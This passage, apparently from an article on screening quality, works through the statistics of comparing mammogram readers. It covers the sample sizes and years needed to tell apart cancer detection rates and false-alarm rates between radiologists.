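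If the rota determines who arbitrates, a programme could compare readers much as economists compared bail judges. But cancers are rare, even among disputed mammograms. Of the 8,732 arbitrations in the UK study, only 584 involved a woman with cancer, or about 53 for each of the 22 readers. A reader's success rate on 53 cancers has a standard error of up to seven percentage points.

Comparing the readers who see every mammogram is also slow. If the German radiologists had shared the work equally, each would have read about 4,700 mammograms a year, including about 29 with cancers that the programme detected. By the formula used for the fraud analysts, distinguishing a radiologist who spots 85% of these cancers from one who spots 90% takes about 680 cancers each, or 23 years of work. A test set with many known cancers would be much faster, though radiologists may read more carefully when they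 know it is a test.

False alarms accumulate far more quickly. A programme needs about 2,500 mammograms from each radiologist, or six to seven months of work, to distinguish one who flags 6% of healthy women from one who flags 8%. It could soon learn which readers raise fewer false alarms, but it would need other evidence to make sure they weren't also missing more cancers.
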